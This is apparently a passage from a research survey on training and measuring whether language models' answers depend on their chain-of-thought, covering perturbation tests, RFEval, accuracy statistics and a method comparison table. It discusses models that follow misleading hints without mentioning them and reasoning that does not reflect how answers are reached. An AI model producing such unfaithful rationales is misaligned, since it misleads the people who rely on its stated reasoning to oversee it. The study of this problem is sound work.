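| Paraphrase the rationale | Original answer | Original answer | Original answer | Some other answer |

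Paraphrasing detects only the last of these models, so the first two edits are essential. Filler text of the same length, which Mendi and Bent used, adds a control for changes caused only by disrupting the usual format.

The test should include kinds of edit that the model never saw in training, because a model can learn to recognize familiar edits even in new questions. Hase and Potts trained on six kinds of cue and kept six others for testing. The test cues were weaker, changing 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers compared with 35% for the training cues. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and generic changes to the question, so success on one unseen cue is little evidence of success on a different kind of change.

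When a second model produces the score, the trainer should repeat the scoring with a different one. The Stanford team rescored the same rationales with GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o-mini, and the changes in SR under the two scorers had a correlation of 0.97. This agreement is reassuring, but two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

### Length, position and self-correction

Dependence scores can change just because a model writes more or less. In the Stanford team's results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, tasks with longer rationales tended to have higher SR (correlation 0.59) and higher CIR. The position of an edit also matters. When Jia and Mu damaged a step a quarter of the way through the rationale, 33.5% of continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 22.5% when they damaged a step three quarters of the way through. The share was 19.7% with one or two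 steps left and 41.0% with nine or more. A model that learns to write longer rationales could therefore appear more dependent on them, because an edit at the same relative position leaves more steps in which the error can spread. Comparisons should match the length of the rationale and the number of steps after the edit.

The trainer should also let the model continue after the edit, and count open corrections separately from silent ones. Language models are unreliable at telling the two apart. Jia and Mu had a judge classify the same continuations, all of which reached the right answer, under four versions of its instructions, and the share classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. People drew the distinction consistently, with two labelers agreeing on 97.4% of 500 continuations. In the cases available for comparison, their consensus matched the judge's main instructions only 63% of the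 time, and a stricter definition of correction 84% of the time. A trainer should choose the instructions by checking them against human labels, then use the same ones before and after training.

### How difficulty changes the rationale's role

Jia and Mu found that models follow damaged rationales more often on difficult problems. The table gives the share of Gemma-2-9B's continuations that ended in a wrong answer, and separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of the kind of damage.

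| Damage | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of damage for 0.8%. These shares cover only the variation that the regression explains, and they understate how much the kind of damage can matter. On multistep arithmetic, the effect of changing a number was 46 points larger than that of a false statement. An edit has to affect the calculation to be a good test of whether the model uses that calculation.

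The clearest evidence comes from 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and the same kinds of damage. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The contrast with BIG-Bench Hard is less certain because the scoring program sometimes marked right answers there as wrong. In a random sample, the error rate was 24% by human labels and 44% by the program and judge. The human-labeled rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three sets stayed the same.

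Difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma, ended in a wrong answer 57.2% of the time overall, compared with 27.8% for Gemma. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B also fits the pattern, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception. As its accuracy fell from 52.4% on MMLU to 38.5% on GSM8K and 20.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, its error rate after damage rose from 2.7% to 5.1% and 16.8%. But even on its hardest set, it followed far fewer errors than Llama did on sets where Llama was more accurate, perhaps because its training on reasoning taught it to check its work.

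If training makes a model more capable, the model can repair more errors in its rationales, so its dependence score may fall even if it uses them as much as before. The score may also rise because training has damaged the model and it repairs fewer errors. A dependence score is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy figure. The trainer should group the test questions by how often the untrained model solves them without a rationale, and compare the trained and untrained models within each group. For measures such as COS, which count only correctly answered questions, the comparison should use the questions that both models answered correctly.

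### RFEval as an outside test

Testing the model on a benchmark that the method's designers didn't build is a useful check, and RFEval, from Han and colleagues, is the most suitable one covered here. It has 7,186 items in seven areas: code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical research, law and reviews of scientific papers. Each item pairs a question with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, GPT-5 screened them, and people checked a sample.

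The model first answers the question normally. Then the program puts the flawed argument at the start of the model's own reasoning and lets it continue. For each run, o3 identifies which answer the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support. Han and colleagues call this the stance of each part. A model passes an item if it meets two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** in both runs, each part supports the same answer as the text before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that text.
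- **Causal influence:** after the flawed argument, the model's new reasoning or its final answer supports a different answer than it did in the normal run.

Items count only if the flawed argument opposes the model's original reasoning. Otherwise, an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

Suppose a model normally reasons to B, and the flawed argument supports C. If the model continues from the argument and answers C, it passes, although the answer is wrong. If it answers B without mentioning the argument, it fails both conditions. If it points out the flaw, returns to its original reasoning and answers B, it is consistent but fails the second condition, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. As defined, RFEval penalizes an open correction, which is the response a user would most want. Trainers who use it should report the two conditions separately and count open corrections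 as a third outcome.

Across 12 open models, 50.3% of the counted items passed. The pass rate was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for law (70%). It did not consistently rise with model size. Qwen3's pass rate rose from 42% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, while gpt-oss's fell from 32% at 20 billion to 28% at 120 billion.

The example also shows that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in Han and colleagues' sense, since the model that coherently followed the flawed argument was faithful but wrong, and the one that silently recovered was right but unfaithful. In their data, the correlation between accuracy and the pass rate was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after they controlled for differences between models and between tasks. A modest positive link is still possible, but accuracy can't replace a separate test of faithfulness.

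Training can change which items count in RFEval, because it changes the model's original reasoning. For Olmo-3, 42% of the items counted for the base model and 70% after supervised fine-tuning, so the two pass rates come from different sets of questions. A before-and-after comparison should use only the items that count for both. RFEval also requires access to the model's reasoning, which companies often block. When Han and colleagues put the argument in an earlier turn of the conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had written.

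None of the 12 models evaluated with RFEval was trained with the methods in the preceding sections. Running RFEval on a model trained with CSR would be especially informative, because RFEval's flawed arguments are much longer and more varied than the swapped operators used in CSR training.

### Unseen tasks, hints and refusals

Measuring accuracy only on the training tasks can miss a loss on other tasks, as happened when Gemma-3-4B was trained with the CIR reward. A test should therefore include tasks the model was not trained on, chosen before training so that nobody can pick the favorable ones afterward.

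The test should also include misleading hints and unanswerable questions, since CRoS made the model worse at handling both. For hints, the share of all questions on which the model follows a hint without mentioning it is more useful than the acknowledgment rate alone.

Many methods have a setting that trades accuracy for dependence on the stated reasoning, so a result at one setting doesn't show the trade-off. *CASE* reports StrategyQA results for different amounts of masking. As the share of the question hidden from the model when it answers rose from 0% to 10% and 20%, the early-answering score rose from 0.222 to 0.256 and 0.326, while accuracy barely changed (71.8%, 71.2% and 72.0%). As with Viteri and colleagues' models, part of the gain is automatic because the model can't see the whole question.

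### How large a drop has to be

If a model answers n test problems and gets a share p right, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about 1.6 points.

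CSR's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.8 points below that of standard fine-tuning, a difference of about 11 problems. This is half a standard error, so by itself it can't be distinguished from zero, but it isn't good evidence that CSR preserves accuracy either. If the two runs are treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.3. An unpaired comparison would need about 20,000 problems for a drop of 0.8 points to equal two standard errors. CSR's gain of 62.7 points in COS is far too large to be sampling error, but there are doubts about what COS measures.

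Smaller tests give noisier comparisons. Yu and colleagues first compared rewards on 500 unseen problems, where the standard error of a difference is about 3.1 points at their accuracy levels. CRoS beat the outcome reward by 5.0 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and SR by 3.0 points, or less than one standard error. On 2,500 problems, its lead over the outcome reward fell to slightly less than the standard error of 1.4 points. They also argue that the advantage of CRoS grows with difficulty. On the training tasks, their evidence is that CRoS beat the next best reward by 33.5% to 33.0% and 31.5% to 31.0% at the two hardest levels. Each of those tests had 200 problems, so each lead is a single problem.

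Jia and colleagues found that CoT Gradient's accuracy curve matched that of ordinary GRPO on 1,000 mathematics problems, but a test of that size could easily miss a loss of 2 or 3 percentage points at any single training step. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is 2.2 percentage points.

A paired test is more sensitive because it uses the fact that both models answered the same problems. Let b be the number of problems that only the baseline solved, and c the number that only the new model solved. Then:

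- drop in accuracy = (b − c) / n
- standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

Suppose that b is 36 and c is 25 on GSM8K. The drop is again 11 problems, or 0.8 points, but the standard error is √61 / 1,319, or 0.6 points. If b is 16 and c is 5, the drop is the same but the standard error is 0.35 points, so the evidence of a loss is fairly convincing. The calculation requires knowing which problems each model solved, so researchers should publish those records along with the averages.

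A paired test compares only two particular trained models, so it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. Two runs of the same method can produce very different models, as Mendi and Bent's did. Hase and Potts handled this well by running each experiment with five random seeds and using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the test questions and the seeds to estimate how much the result varies.

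It also helps to decide in advance how large an accuracy loss would matter. If the limit is 1 point, the training passes only if the 95% interval excludes losses of 1 point or more. In the example with b = 36, the interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.3, so the training fails even though the drop isn't statistically significant.

### The methods side by side

The table collects results from the preceding sections. Changes are in percentage points unless the measure has its own scale. Accuracy on unseen tasks comes from Yu and colleagues' 2,500-problem test.

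| Method | Baseline | Perturbation in training | Measure | Resembles the objective? | Change in measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINTO | Same models, ordinary training | Masked or random tokens | LAS | No | +1.0 to +5.4 | +0.3 to +3.8 |
| SCOTT | No counterfactual loss | Rationales for wrong answers | Simulator's gain in accuracy | No | Rose on four datasets | About the same |
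| CSR, GSM8K | Standard fine-tuning | Changed operators | COS | Almost identical | +62.7 | −0.8 |
| FRODO | Fine-tuning on rationales | Rationales for wrong answers | Indirect effect | Yes | +2.0 to +7.7 | +4.7 to +5.7 |
| Markovian training | Question left visible | Question hidden | Accuracy lost after damage | Partly | +8.9 | −3.6 |
| CIR reward | Outcome reward | Shortened rationales | CIR | Identical | Rose | About the same; −8.2 on unseen tasks |
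| SR reward | Outcome reward | Question hidden from a second model | SR | Identical | Rose | About the same; −3.0 on unseen tasks |
| Mendi and Bent's bonus | Correctness reward | Shortened rationales | Effect of filler minus effect of cutting | Partly | +5.6 | −2.0 to +2.9 |
| CRoS | Outcome reward | Reordered steps | Hint acknowledgment | No | +15.2 | +1.3 on unseen tasks |
| CoT Gradient, mathematics | Ordinary GRPO | None | Hint acknowledgment | No | Stable instead of falling | About the same |
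| CST, planted cues | Untrained model | Cues added to questions | G-mean | Almost identical | +31 to +48 | Usually −1 to −2 |
| REMUL, Qwen3-14B | Correctness reward | Shortened rationales | Early answering | Partly | +0.073 | −1.0 |

The table can't be used to rank the methods. A 62.7-point gain in COS and a 7.7-point gain in the indirect effect are on different scales, and the models range from T5-base, with 220 million parameters, to Qwen3-235B. Even the scores for PINTO and SCOTT aren't comparable, because SCOTT's leaves out the correction for rationales that give away the answer.

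The choice of baseline can determine whether a method appears to gain or lose accuracy. REMUL scored 1.0 point lower in accuracy than a model rewarded for correct answers, but 1.7 points higher than the untrained model. CST's baseline is the untrained model, so its row doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of further training in general.

In FRODO's row, the accuracy gains are for T5-large, but the larger of the two changes in the indirect effect is for the 3-billion-parameter T5. Paul and colleagues report a smaller accuracy gain in their introduction (2 to 3 points) than in their T5-large results.

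The measures in the rows marked "No" assess what the rationale tells a reader, not whether the answer depends on it. The table therefore doesn't show any method clearly making answers more dependent on the rationale, as measured by a test unlike the method's training. The closest evidence comes from more detailed results: CSR's response to kinds of edit it hadn't trained on, the larger loss of accuracy in SCOTT's students when random tokens replaced half the rationale, and Jia and colleagues' test that changed the professor's guess inside the rationale.

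The accuracy column also doesn't show that models can be made to depend on their stated reasoning without losing accuracy. PINTO and FRODO made gains, but they were trained on extra examples that their baselines didn't get. The three results on unseen tasks all come from one 4-billion-parameter model trained on two kinds of puzzle.
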